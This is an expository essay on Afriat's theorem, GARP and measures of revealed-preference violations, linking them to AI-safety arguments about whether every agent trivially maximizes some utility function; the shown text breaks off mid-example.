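# Afriat's theorem and whether any behavior can be rationalized as utility maximization

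## What Afriat's theorem says

Afriat's theorem, a result in economics, gives a test of whether a shopper's purchases could have been made by someone who always picks the best affordable option by one fixed standard of better and worse. The test uses only what the shopper bought on a finite number of occasions, and at what prices, and anyone can do it by arithmetic. Sydney Afriat presented it in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964), which the *International Economic Review* published in 1967. Some purchase records pass the test and others fail, so the theorem is in tension with a remark common in debates about AI, that every agent trivially maximizes some utility function.

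### Bundles, budgets and revealed preference

A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good, so (4, 1) means four units of the first good and one of the second. Prices are a list of the same length. The cost of a bundle x at prices p, written p·x, is the sum of each price times the matching quantity. At prices (1, 2), the bundle (4, 1) costs 4 + 2 = 6. In the theory, the budget for each occasion is whatever the shopper spent, and a bundle is affordable if it cost no more than that.

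A utility function gives every possible bundle a number, with higher numbers for better bundles. It rationalizes a record of choices if it rates every observed choice at least as high as everything else that was available. The same function must apply to every observation, so the shopper's preferences must stay the same throughout, as Polisson and Renou (2016) stress in *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s ‘Eternal Darkness’*. If a person's tastes changed halfway through the record, it may well be impossible to rationalize, even if no purchase was a mistake at the time.

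An observer cannot see utility, so the test compares purchases. If the shopper bought x when y was affordable, x is directly revealed preferred to y. If a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y through other bundles, x is indirectly revealed preferred to y. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that, across the whole record, whenever x is revealed preferred to y, directly or indirectly, x did not cost strictly less than y when the shopper bought y. Loosely, a shopper who has shown that they like x at least as much as y should not pay extra to get y instead of x.

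Three small records, each with two goods and two purchases, show how this works.

| Data set | Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 6 | 9 |
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 4) | 6 | 9 |
| B | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | 9 | 6 |
| B | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 |
| C | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 6 | 5 |
| C | (2, 1) | (1, 4) | 6 | 9 |

In data set A neither bundle was affordable when the shopper bought the other. GARP holds, but only because no comparison ever arises.

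Data set B has the same two bundles and the same two price lists, but pairs them the other way round. At prices (1, 2) the shopper paid 9 for (1, 4) when (4, 1) cost 6, so (1, 4) is revealed preferred to (4, 1). At prices (2, 1) the shopper paid 9 for (4, 1) when (1, 4) cost only 6, so the preference is also revealed in the other direction, and GARP fails. B looks odd even without the axiom, because the shopper could have bought the same two bundles for 12 in total instead of 18 by swapping the two purchases.

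Data set C passes, and this time failure was possible. The shopper paid 6 for (3, 3) when (1, 4) cost 5, so (3, 3) is revealed preferred to (1, 4). On the other occasion (3, 3) cost 9, which was more than the shopper spent, so buying (1, 4) does not contradict that preference. If the shopper had instead bought (1, 4) at prices (1, 3), it would have cost 13 when (3, 3) cost 12, and the data set would have failed.

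The axiom has to cover chains of purchases because three purchases can be inconsistent together even when every pair is consistent. Suppose there are three goods, and a shopper buys a single unit of one good each time: good 1 at prices (2, 1, 3), good 2 at prices (3, 2, 1), and good 3 at prices (1, 3, 2). Every purchase costs 2. Good 2 cost 1 when the shopper bought good 1, good 3 cost 1 when the shopper bought good 2, and good 1 cost 1 when the shopper bought good 3. Any two of these purchases are consistent with each other. For instance, the shopper chose good 1 over good 2 in the first purchase, but could not have afforded good 1 in the second, when it cost 3. All three together are inconsistent because they imply that the shopper prefers good 1 to good 2, good 2 to good 3, and good 3 to good 1.

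### The theorem

Take a finite record in which all prices are positive, and let xi be the bundle that the shopper bought at prices pi. In the formulation of Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat’s Theorem*, the following four conditions are equivalent, so that a record which meets any one of them meets them all:

1. Some locally nonsatiated utility function rationalizes the record. (Local nonsatiation is the assumption that near every bundle, however small the neighborhood, there is another that the chooser strictly prefers.)
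2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers φi and positive numbers λi, one of each for every purchase, that solve the Afriat inequalities: φj ≤ φi + λi pi·(xj − xi) for every pair of purchases i and j.
4. Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalizes the record.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, interpret φi in these inequalities as the utility of bundle xi and λi as the marginal utility of income, roughly the extra utility that one more unit of money would have provided on occasion i. The term pi·(xj − xi) is how much more xj would have cost than xi at the prices on occasion i. Each inequality therefore says that the utility of xj can exceed that of xi by at most this extra cost, converted into utility at the rate λi. For data set B, the two inequalities are φ2 ≤ φ1 − 3λ1 and φ1 ≤ φ2 − 3λ2.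 Since both λs are positive, each φ would have to be smaller than the other, so there is no solution. When a solution exists, one can write down a rationalizing utility function directly from it.

In the last condition, continuity means that utility does not jump between neighboring bundles, and strictly increasing means that a bundle with more of some good and no less of any other has higher utility. Concavity means that a mixture of two bundles, such as half of each, has at least the average of their utilities. With a single good, this means diminishing returns, where each further unit adds no more utility than the one before it.

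If a locally nonsatiated utility function can rationalize a finite set of data, then so can a continuous, increasing and concave one. Local nonsatiation is a much weaker assumption than monotonicity, since it requires only that every bundle has a better one nearby, not that more is better. Fostel and colleagues conclude that no finite set of data can refute continuity, monotonicity or concavity.

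Suppose, for example, that a shopper's utility is the sum of the squares of the quantities of two goods. This shopper dislikes mixtures, because six units of either good alone give a utility of 36, while three units of each give only 18. So the function is not concave. But at any prices the shopper spends everything on the cheaper good, and those purchases are also optimal for someone whose utility is the plain sum of the two quantities, which is concave because it is linear. The two functions differ most at bundles that the shopper never buys at any prices. Paul Samuelson, the economist who founded revealed preference theory, wrote in 1950 that such points are "shrouded in eternal darkness", and Polisson and Renou's title alludes to this phrase.

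### Why a constant utility function does not count

The definition of rationalizing allows a utility function that gives every bundle the same number. Under such a function every bundle is equally good, so each purchase in data set B is at least as good as everything else that was affordable. The same is true of the three-good cycle and any other record. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without some further restriction, utility maximization has no testable implications.

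Reny (2014), in *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, mentions another function with the same problem as the constant one. It gives utility 1 to every bundle the shopper ever chose and 0 to all the rest. It looks less empty than a constant because it ranks some bundles above others, but one can build it for any record after the fact.

Local nonsatiation excludes both the constant function, under which no bundle is better than any other, and Reny's function, under which no bundle is better than a chosen one. The assumption also gives the test its force, because it implies that a shopper strictly prefers the chosen bundle to any bundle that would have cost less. In the first purchase in data set B, the shopper paid 9 for (1, 4) when (4, 1) cost 6, so every bundle close enough to (4, 1) was affordable too. By local nonsatiation, one of those nearby bundles is strictly better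 than (4, 1), and (1, 4) must be at least as good as that bundle, since the shopper chose it. So (1, 4) is strictly better than (4, 1). The same reasoning applied to the second purchase makes (4, 1) strictly better than (1, 4), which is impossible.

The assumption is weak for ordinary consumption. It does not specify which goods the shopper likes or how much, and it does not require the shopper to always want more of everything. Reny uses an even weaker assumption, that any bundle costing strictly less than the chosen one has strictly lower utility, which is still enough to exclude the trivial functions. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because any behavior can be explained by supposing that the shopper is indifferent between all bundles.

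### From Samuelson to Varian

Samuelson introduced the subject in 1938 with what economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference: if x is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle y, then y must not be directly revealed preferred to x. This is not sufficient to recover a utility function, though according to Fostel and colleagues, Samuelson thought it was. The weak axiom only compares bundles two at a time, and the three-good cycle above satisfies it. Hendrik Houthakker fixed this in 1950 with the strong axiom, which excludes cycles of any length.

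Both men assumed, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out, that the observer knows the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income. Nobody has data like that. Afriat started from a finite list of purchases and relaxed the strong axiom slightly to allow for ties. Suppose that at prices (1, 1) a shopper buys (4, 2) one week and (2, 4) the next, spending 6 each time. Each bundle was affordable when the shopper bought the other, which violates the strong axiom, since that axiom suits consumers who have a single best bundle for every budget. The relaxed version, GARP, still holds because neither bundle cost strictly less than the other, and the shopper may like them equally.

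Afriat called his condition cyclical consistency. Fostel and colleagues report that his original proof is correct only when no two bundles in the record cost the same at the prices of either purchase. Erwin Diewert in 1973 and Hal Varian in 1982 proved the general case. Diewert connected the theorem to linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Varian named the condition GARP and gave a fast procedure for checking it.

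### The kind of choice the theorem covers

The classical theorem concerns a consumer who can buy goods in any quantity, at fixed prices per unit, from a budget that the observer knows. Later work has relaxed most of these assumptions, though sometimes with weaker results.

If goods come only in whole units, a person who maximizes utility can violate GARP, since a cheaper bundle may have no better affordable bundle near it. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, this problem disappears if the consumer can also buy at least one divisible good, even one that the observer does not see. If the price per unit changes with the quantity, as with bulk discounts, a natural extension of GARP still works as a test for utility maximization. However, Quah and Tang (2026) note in *Revealed Convex Preference* that passing this test no longer guarantees that the data can be explained by convex preferences,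 under which a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. They supply a separate test for convex preferences and show that GARP remains sufficient when the unaffordable bundles form a convex set, that is, when every mixture of two unaffordable bundles is itself unaffordable.

Reny proved that GARP remains necessary and sufficient when the record of purchases is infinite, but gave examples that no concave utility function can rationalize. So if a whole demand function is inconsistent with utility maximization, some finite number of purchases is enough to show it. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (De Pascale and Pegon, 2026) goes further and allows infinitely many goods and prices of either sign. Its condition is weaker than GARP, because it excludes only cycles in which every step involves a strict saving. Its guarantee is also weaker, since bundles strictly cheaper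 than the chosen one are strictly worse, but an equally expensive one may be better.

The observer has to know what alternatives the shopper had. Without the prices, data set B shows only that the shopper bought (1, 4) once and (4, 1) once, which is not evidence for or against utility maximization.

Afriat's theorem also does not involve probabilities. The shopper picks a bundle and gets exactly that bundle. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) therefore treats the theorem as a test of preferences and uses a separate result, due to Bruno de Finetti, as the test of whether probabilities are coherent. The hypothesis that people maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of possible outcomes, is more specific than utility maximization, and economists have had to develop other tests for it.

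## How the utility function is built, and how much a pass shows

### From the inequalities to a utility function

Suppose that the numbers φi and λi solve the Afriat inequalities for some record of purchases. Each purchase then supplies a linear formula, φi + λi pi·(x − xi), which is the right-hand side of its inequalities with any bundle x in place of xj. Afriat's utility function is the smallest of these values:

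U(x) = the minimum, over all purchases i, of φi + λi pi·(x − xi)

Fostel and colleagues give the proof that U rationalizes the record, which takes two steps.

1. Every purchased bundle xj has utility φj. At xj, formula j equals φj, because the difference in cost is zero. Any other formula i equals φi + λi pi·(xj − xi), which is at least φj by the Afriat inequalities. So the minimum is φj.
2. No affordable bundle is better than xj. If x cost no more than xj at prices pj, then pj·(x − xj) is zero or negative, so formula j is at most φj at x. U(x) is the minimum of all the formulas, so it is at most φj too.

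U is also continuous, strictly increasing and concave. Each formula has these properties because it is linear and, since prices and λs are positive, rises with the quantity of every good. The minimum of several such functions has them too.

In data set C, the shopper bought (3, 3) at prices (1, 1) and (1, 4) at prices (2, 1), and spent 6 each time. The Afriat inequalities are φ2 ≤ φ1 − λ1 and φ1 ≤ φ2 + 3λ2. One solution is φ1 = 1, φ2 = 0 and both λs equal to 1. For a bundle with a units of the first good and b of the second, this gives

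U = min(a + b − 5, 2a + b − 6)

Then (3, 3) has utility 1 and (1, 4) has utility 0. Any bundle that costs at most 6 at prices (1, 1) has a + b ≤ 6, so its utility is at most 1. Any bundle that costs at most 6 at prices (2, 1) has 2a + b ≤ 6, so its utility is at most 0. Both purchases were therefore optimal, but neither was the only optimal choice. At prices (1, 1), for example, the bundle (2, 4) would have been just as good as (3, 3).

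### From GARP to the inequalities

The harder part of the theorem is proving that the inequalities have a solution whenever GARP holds. Fostel and colleagues prove this by induction, adding one purchase at a time. Let aij = pi·(xj − xi), the extra cost of buying xj instead of xi at prices pi. If aij is negative, the shopper passed up a cheaper xj to buy xi. Assume for now that there are no ties, meaning that aij is never zero for two different purchases.

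The first step is to find an occasion on which no other bundle in the record was strictly cheaper than the one the shopper bought. If there were no such occasion, we could start at any purchase, move to a bundle that was strictly cheaper on that occasion, then to one that was strictly cheaper when the shopper bought that bundle, and so on. Because the record is finite, this path would eventually return to a purchase it had already visited, forming a cycle of strictly cheaper bundles, which GARP forbids. So the occasion exists, and we can number it n.

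We set purchase n aside. The other purchases still satisfy GARP, because any cycle among them would also be a cycle in the full record. We assume by induction that their inequalities have a solution. With a single purchase, any φ and any positive λ will do. We only have to choose φn and λn.

- Choose φn low enough that φn ≤ φi + λi ain for every earlier purchase i. There are finitely many upper limits, so this is always possible.
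- Choose λn high enough that φj ≤ φn + λn anj for every earlier purchase j. This is possible because every anj is positive, so the right-hand side grows without limit as λn grows.

All the inequalities now hold. In data set C, we set aside purchase 2, since (3, 3) was too expensive on that occasion. With φ1 = 1 and λ1 = 1, the first rule requires φ2 ≤ 0. If φ2 = 0, the second rule requires λ2 ≥ 1/3, and the solution above used λ2 = 1.

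The last step can fail when anj is zero, meaning that xj cost exactly as much as xn when the shopper bought xn. Raising λn then has no effect on the inequality, which becomes φj ≤ φn. This sets a lower limit on φn that may conflict with the upper limits. Fostel and colleagues avoid the conflict by tightening the problem before they solve the smaller one. Wherever anj is zero, they replace each aij with ain if ain is smaller, which keeps φj at or below every upper limit on φn. They then show that the altered numbers still satisfy GARP. If an altered step from i to j completed a forbidden cycle, replacing it with a step from i to n and another from n to j would give a forbidden cycle in the original record, so that record would already have violated GARP.

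The λs matter because GARP is less strict than it may look. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, consider a shopper who buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). The shopper spends 10 in total and could have spent 8 by swapping the two purchases. GARP still holds because the shopper could not afford (2, 2) on the first occasion. The second occasion might be a holiday, when people eat more even though food is expensive. The Afriat inequalities have solutions here only if λ1 is at least twice λ2, which makes sense because a unit of money bought twice as much on the first occasion.

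Varian's procedure checks GARP without going through every cycle. It first lists all the direct comparisons, then uses a standard algorithm to find every pair of bundles connected by a chain of them, and finally checks each connected pair for a violation. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of purchases, so twice as many purchases take about eight times as long.

### What a pass leaves open

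Fostel and colleagues warn against inferring too much from the constructed function. If the shopper, when buying each bundle, could not have afforded any of the others, the inequalities have a solution for every possible ranking of the bundles.

Data set A, with (4, 1) as the first purchase and (1, 4) as the second, is such a case. With both λs equal to 1, setting φ1 = 1 and φ2 = 0 gives U = min(a + 2b − 5, 2a + b − 6), which ranks (4, 1) above (1, 4). Setting φ1 = 0 and φ2 = 1 gives U = min(a + 2b − 6, 2a + b − 5), which reverses the ranking. Both functions rationalize the data. Data set C is more informative. Its first inequality requires φ2 to be lower than φ1, so every solution ranks (3, 3) above (1, 4).

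This freedom is also why a finite record cannot refute concavity. For a concave function, each step up in utility must be small enough compared with the step below it, and the costs in the record determine how small. Polisson and Renou show that for any finite record, a single ratio is small enough for every step. In their example with three bundles, the utilities are 0, 1/2 and 3/4, so the second step is half the first. The utilities can be chosen this way because the record constrains the order of the bundles much more than the distances between them.

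An infinite record may require smaller and smaller ratios, with no positive number that works for all of them. Reny therefore extended the theorem to infinite records by building the utility function without λs, adding up savings along chains of purchases instead. One of Reny's counterexamples to concavity is the utility function b + √(a + b²). At utility level k, a shopper with this function always values one unit of the second good as much as 2k units of the first, so the indifference curves, which connect equally good bundles, are straight lines that are not parallel. A record of every bundle, together with prices at which this shopper would buy it, satisfies GARP, but no concave utility function rationalizes it. By Afriat's theorem, every finite part of the record does have a concave utility function that rationalizes it.

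### How easy the test was to pass

A pass is weak evidence if almost any behavior would have passed. The usual way to measure this, from Bronars's *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (1987), is to simulate shoppers who choose at random from the same budgets. The share who fail is the power of the test. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing at random on their budget lines.

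With two purchases of two goods, the power can be calculated by hand. In data set A, the bundles that cost exactly 6 form one line at prices (1, 2) and another at prices (2, 1), and the lines cross at (2, 2). GARP fails only if the shopper picks a bundle from the part of each line that lies inside the other budget, which is a third of its length. A random shopper therefore fails with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The probability is the same for data set B, which has the same prices and equal spending on both occasions, so the shopper in B failed a test that a random shopper would pass with probability 8/9.

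The test has zero power for data set C. The second budget lies entirely within the first, and the two lines touch only at (0, 6), so the shopper could have failed only by picking exactly that bundle at prices (1, 1). The choices still reveal a preference for (3, 3) over (1, 4), but they are no evidence that the shopper is consistent. In general, the test is informative only if the budgets cross.

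Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that random choices are more likely to satisfy GARP when there are more goods. In their illustration with two budgets, the share of possible choices that satisfy GARP rises from 0.82 with two goods to 0.95 with three. For any fixed number of purchases, the share that fails shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices stay within fixed bounds and keep varying across goods.

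The reason is that random spending over many goods is rarely lopsided enough to create a revealed-preference cycle, just as a long series of coin flips rarely comes up mostly heads. If every price is measured as a fraction of the budget for that occasion, any cycle must include at least one step from an occasion i to an occasion j where prices were higher on average at i than at j. The shopper could have afforded the bundle from j on occasion i only if that bundle leaned heavily toward the goods that were relatively cheap at i.

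Crawford and Tian also ran simulations with price variation matched to grocery purchases by 2,100 households in the Denver area. With 10 purchases, more than 90% of random choices passed once there were 9 goods. Even with 50 purchases, 95% passed when there were 20 goods. With 24 goods and 10 purchases, 99.96% passed, so a pass would have been almost no evidence of utility maximization.

One partial remedy is to test a stricter hypothesis, such as that the shopper's utility is a sum of separate utilities for different groups of goods. With the same 24 goods in six groups of four, only 0.5% of random choices passed. But a failure may then mean only that the grouping was wrong. Another partial remedy is to choose budgets that cross often. With 20 goods, one established experimental design with 25 budgets reduced the share of random choices that passed from 99% to 60%. Adapting each budget to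 the previous choice, so that the last bundle is always just affordable, made the test weaker. With 10 goods, 97% of random choices passed, compared with 77% for budgets with ordinary random prices.

### How badly a record fails

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) examined two years of supermarket purchases by 494 households and found that 396 violated GARP at some point. A pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish a mistake of a few cents from choices that make no sense at all, so economists have developed measures of how severe violations are.

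The most common is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1973. It relaxes the test by shrinking the budgets. For a number e between 0 and 1, bundle x now counts as revealed preferred to y only if y cost at most e times what the shopper paid for x. The CCEI is the highest e at which the violations disappear, or more exactly the upper limit of the values at which GARP holds. In data set B, the shopper paid 9 each time when the other bundle cost 6. The comparisons stop contradicting each other once the budgets shrink from 9 to 6:

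CCEI = 6/9 = 2/3

The money pump index, which Echenique and colleagues introduced, measures how much money a trader could extract from the shopper. In data set B, the trader buys (1, 4) for 6 at prices (2, 1) and sells it to the shopper for 9 at prices (1, 2). The trader also buys (4, 1) for 6 at prices (1, 2) and sells it for 9 at prices (2, 1). The index is the total profit divided by the shopper's total spending:

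Money pump index = ((9 − 6) + (9 − 6)) / (9 + 9) = 6/18 = 1/3

The trader is imaginary, and Echenique and colleagues take no position on whether markets really exploit people this way. For the households that violated GARP, the index was typically about 6% of food spending. Echenique and colleagues could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained violations of that size.

The CCEI is easy to compute but harder to interpret. People often describe it as the share of income that the shopper did not waste. Echenique (2021) questions this reading and shows that a person with less stable preferences than another can get a higher score, which is a problem for anyone who uses the index to rank people by rationality. Polisson and Quah reply that the index has a clear meaning. If the CCEI is 0.9, there is a well-behaved utility function for which the shopper never overspent by more than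 about 10%, given the utility they obtained. For every such function, there was at least one occasion when they could have saved about 10% or more. Dziewulski, in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, interprets the index psychologically, as reflecting how different two bundles must be before the shopper can tell them apart.

These interpretations give the number a meaning, but they do not resolve the objection about ranking people. The bound that Polisson and Quah describe applies to each purchase separately, and the index does not measure total waste. As Echenique and colleagues point out, it also depends only on the link in a cycle that is easiest to break. Suppose the first prices in data set B were (0.2, 2.2) instead of (1, 2). The shopper would still have paid 9 for (1, 4), but (4, 1) would have cost only 3. The money pump index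 would rise from 1/3 to (6 + 3)/18 = 1/2, while the CCEI would stay at 2/3, because shrinking the other budget to 6 would still break the cycle.

Ties, where another bundle costs exactly what the shopper spent, are the extreme case. In an example from *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024), a shopper buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. On the first occasion (2, 5) cost only 9, and on the second (4, 4) cost exactly 12, so GARP fails. Yet the CCEI is 1, because even the slightest cut to the second budget makes (4, 4) unaffordable, so a perfect score doesn't prove that the data pass GARP. *Revealed Rationality* shows that an experimenter can avoid the problem by drawing prices at random from a continuous range. Such ties then have probability zero, as long as the shopper spends the whole budget and responds only to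 the current prices and budget.

The money pump index for the same record is 3/24, or 1/8, so it does detect the violation, but it can change abruptly when the data change only slightly. If the shopper had bought slightly less of the first good and more of the second on the first occasion, at the same total cost, that bundle would have been slightly too expensive on the second occasion. GARP would hold, and the index would drop from 1/8 to 0. Chen and colleagues prove that no index can both vary continuously with the data and give a perfect score only to records that pass. The CCEI comes close to doing both, since whenever it is 1, arbitrarily small changes to the bundles can make the record pass.

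The money pump index also leaves out savings that do not involve a GARP violation. It is zero for the shopper who bought more food at holiday prices, even though swapping the two purchases would have saved 2 out of 10. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) proposes a stricter index that counts such savings too. Whether they should count depends on whether the shopper had a reason to want more on the expensive occasion, and we cannot tell that from the purchases.

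A more practical drawback is that the money pump index is calculated for a single cycle, and a record can contain many. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example in which three purchases form three violating cycles with indices of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2, for an average of about 0.19. The supermarket data had 26 observations per household, which allows about 4 × 10^25 potential cycles. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) proved that computing the exact mean or median over all violating cycles is intractable for large records, although computing the maximum and minimum is feasible. Kader instead estimates the mean and median from random samples of cycles. This took seconds for the 396 households, and the results were close to those Echenique and colleagues obtained using only cycles of up to four purchases.

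## Whether every behavior maximizes some utility function

Some purchase records fail Afriat's test, and no locally nonsatiated utility function can explain them. Yet the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), showed a simple way to describe any agent as maximizing a utility function. The two results are compatible because Afriat's utility function is defined over bundles of goods, while Shah's is defined over actions together with everything that happened before them.

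### A utility function for any policy

Shah starts from an agent's policy, a rule that gives its action after every possible history. A history is the whole sequence of observations and actions up to some moment. For any history h and action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy earns 1 at every step, and one that does anything else earns less, so the policy maximizes U. This works for every policy. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent whose action for each history was chosen at random in advance. None of them seems to have a goal, and Shah argued that we learn very little about an agent from a description that fits all of them.

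Shah credited the construction to an earlier paper. A commenter who had co-written that paper pointed out that the short version can fail when an episode can end. Suppose an agent's policy is to press an off switch at the first step, which ends the episode with a total utility of 1, but to do something else after any longer history. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it earns 0 for that step, but it can then follow the policy for ten more steps and earn 10, so the policy does not maximize U. Keeping utility at 0 forever after the first deviation fixes this. Shah agreed, and explained that he had assumed episodes that never end, for which either version works.

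### Why no cycle can form

Shah's post does not mention Afriat, and the comparison that follows is this report's inference from their two results.

A GARP violation is a cycle of purchases in which every bundle was available at least twice, once when the shopper bought it and once when the shopper bought something else. In data set B, for example, both (4, 1) and (1, 4) were affordable on both occasions. In Shah's construction, an option is an action together with the history that came before it. Twitching now and twitching a second from now are different options, because the history will be longer by then. No option ever comes up twice, so the agent can't choose an option on one occasion and pass it up on another, and no cycle can form.

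We could also assign utility to complete histories. The agent's whole life is then a single observation, in which it chose one history from those available. A single observation can never violate GARP, because a bundle cannot cost strictly less than itself.

The same trick works on data set B. If we treat the goods in the first purchase as different from the goods in the second, we can rate a bundle of a and b units by a + 2b on the first occasion and by 2a + b on the second. Each purchase is then at least as good as everything else that was affordable, and the shopper always wants more of both goods. Local nonsatiation holds but no longer rules out any behavior. So Afriat's test also relies on the assumption that (4, 1) is the same option on both occasions.

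### Describing options more finely

Philosophers had already run into this problem in the theory of rational choice. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes a man named Maurice who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences form a cycle, but Maurice can explain them. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could have gone mountaineering. If staying home instead of visiting Rome and staying home instead of mountaineering are two different options, the cycle becomes an ordinary ranking, with the first at the top and the second at the bottom.

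The same redescription of options can make anyone's preferences consistent. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor named Herb, whose only aim is a high return, but who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. These preferences violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But they become consistent if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different options. If options can always be divided this way, transitivity doesn't rule out any preferences.

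Mamou (2018) recounts in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that Broome called this the emptiness problem. Broome's solution was to distinguish two options only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. But then we must already know which preferences are rational, and many decision theorists want rationality to require only consistency.

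In *Rational preference* (1996), the philosopher James Dreier tried to keep that view by considering choices that nobody could actually face. Maurice can never choose between being at home, having turned down Rome, and going mountaineering, because if mountaineering is the alternative then Rome is not. But he can imagine this choice, and since he ranks home-instead-of-Rome above Rome and Rome above mountaineering, he has to rank home-instead-of-Rome above mountaineering as well. If he does not, or if he never cared about the distinction, his preferences are irrational after all. This gives transitivity some content again, but it creates a serious problem for revealed preference theory, because an observer who sees only actual choices cannot check how Maurice ranks the imagined options.

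Mamou doubts that the remedy picks out the right people. Someone might have the same cycle as Maurice because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed home. Her preferences seem just as reasonable as his, but it doesn't follow that she would rank home-instead-of-Rome above mountaineering. Filipović has the opposite worry, that Herb could easily have all the imaginary preferences Dreier asks for while his actual preferences looked as circular as before.

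I doubt there is a purely formal way out, and economists don't wait for one.

 

Consumer theory conventionally treats the same quantities as the same option whenever they come up. *Revealed Rationality*, which cites Afriat and proposes GARP as a test for AI models, makes a similar decision when it recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role. Used this way, the theorem provides a test that a model can fail. The claim that every behavior maximizes some utility function comes from constructions like Shah's and from redescribing options, and it does not follow from Afriat's theorem.

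### Utility over final states

In 2024 John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, proved a theorem about utility functions that depend only on the state of the world at a fixed final time. In this setting, the agent can see the current state, and its action fully determines the next one.

If an agent can move between two states, A and B, in one step but always stays put, the only utility functions over final states that fit its behavior are constant. When it starts in A, it ends in A although it could have ended in B, so A must be at least as good as B. When it starts in B, the same reasoning makes B at least as good as A, so the two must be equally good. A utility function over histories fits easily and need not be contrived. For example, it could count the steps at which the state did not change.

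The general proof works backward from the end. The value of a state at an earlier time is the highest final utility the agent can still reach from it, and an optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose an agent following an optimal policy could move to either A or B from each of two different states at the same time step, and would choose A from one and B from the other. Then A and B must have the same value at that time, so the final states it would reach from A and from B have equal utility.

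Each inconsistency of this kind forces two final states to have equal utility. If X and Y must have equal utility, and so must Y and Z, then all three must. If these equalities connect all the final states, only a constant utility function fits the policy. Otherwise, we can group the states that must have equal utility. The remaining preferences between groups contain no cycle, since a cycle would have forced those groups to have equal utility, so we can rank the groups and number them in order. Giving each state its group's number produces a non-constant utility function that fits the policy.

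As in Afriat's theorem, the absence of cycles makes it possible to construct the utility function, and the constant function has to be excluded because it fits any behavior. But this test is harder to fail. A single GARP violation rules out every locally nonsatiated utility function, while in Wentworth's setting the inconsistencies have to connect every final state. Suppose we add a third state, C, with every state reachable from every other, and the agent still stays in A or B but leaves C for A. A utility of 1 for A and B and 0 for C now fits, as if the agent only wanted to avoid C.

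Wentworth concludes that the usual criticism misses the point, because coherence concerns utility over a specific kind of thing, not over just anything. The theorem is most informative about agents that act now to influence a state much later. It does not involve trades or an adversary. It also extends to nearly optimal policies, though tied states can then differ slightly in utility.

The proof assumes that the agent always knows the current state. It fails if the agent is uncertain, because the value of an earlier state is then no longer enough to guide its choice. The theorem also assumes that only the final state matters. If earlier steps can have any rewards we like, every policy is optimal for some rewards that are not constant. The same is true if each state includes a complete record of the past, because no state can then be reached by two routes and the inconsistencies never arise.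 The theorem does not address whether training would make an AI agent care mainly about outcomes.

In the discussion of Shah's post, a critic said it was misleading to write that all behavior can be rationalized, partly because we often know what a system would do in situations that never come up. Shah agreed that the phrase is misleading in isolation, and that expected utility maximization is not vacuous if we know this counterfactual behavior. He still held the narrower view that coherence arguments need some further assumption.

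His concession may go slightly too far. U already fits the agent's behavior after every possible history, including those that never occur. Counterfactual behavior is informative only if the same options come up in different situations, as A and B do in Wentworth's example. For a particular system, it may be fairly clear which options to treat as the same. The critic's example was a bacterium with limited resources that swims in search of food, and Shah agreed that coherence theorems have content in such cases.

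### Why expected utility is a stronger hypothesis

Shah's claim was about expected utility, but the policy in his construction leads to a single known history, so expected utility is the same as utility. As he points out, most of the standard axioms for expected utility concern gambles, and in a world without chance they require little more than transitivity. When outcomes are uncertain, a record of choices can satisfy GARP and still contradict expected utility maximization.

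In data set D, for example, the goods are payoffs that depend on which of two states of the world occurs. The bundle (a, b) pays a in state one and b in state two. The buyer does not know which state will occur.

| Data set | Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 31 |
| D | (1, 2) | (10, 11) | 32 | 4 |

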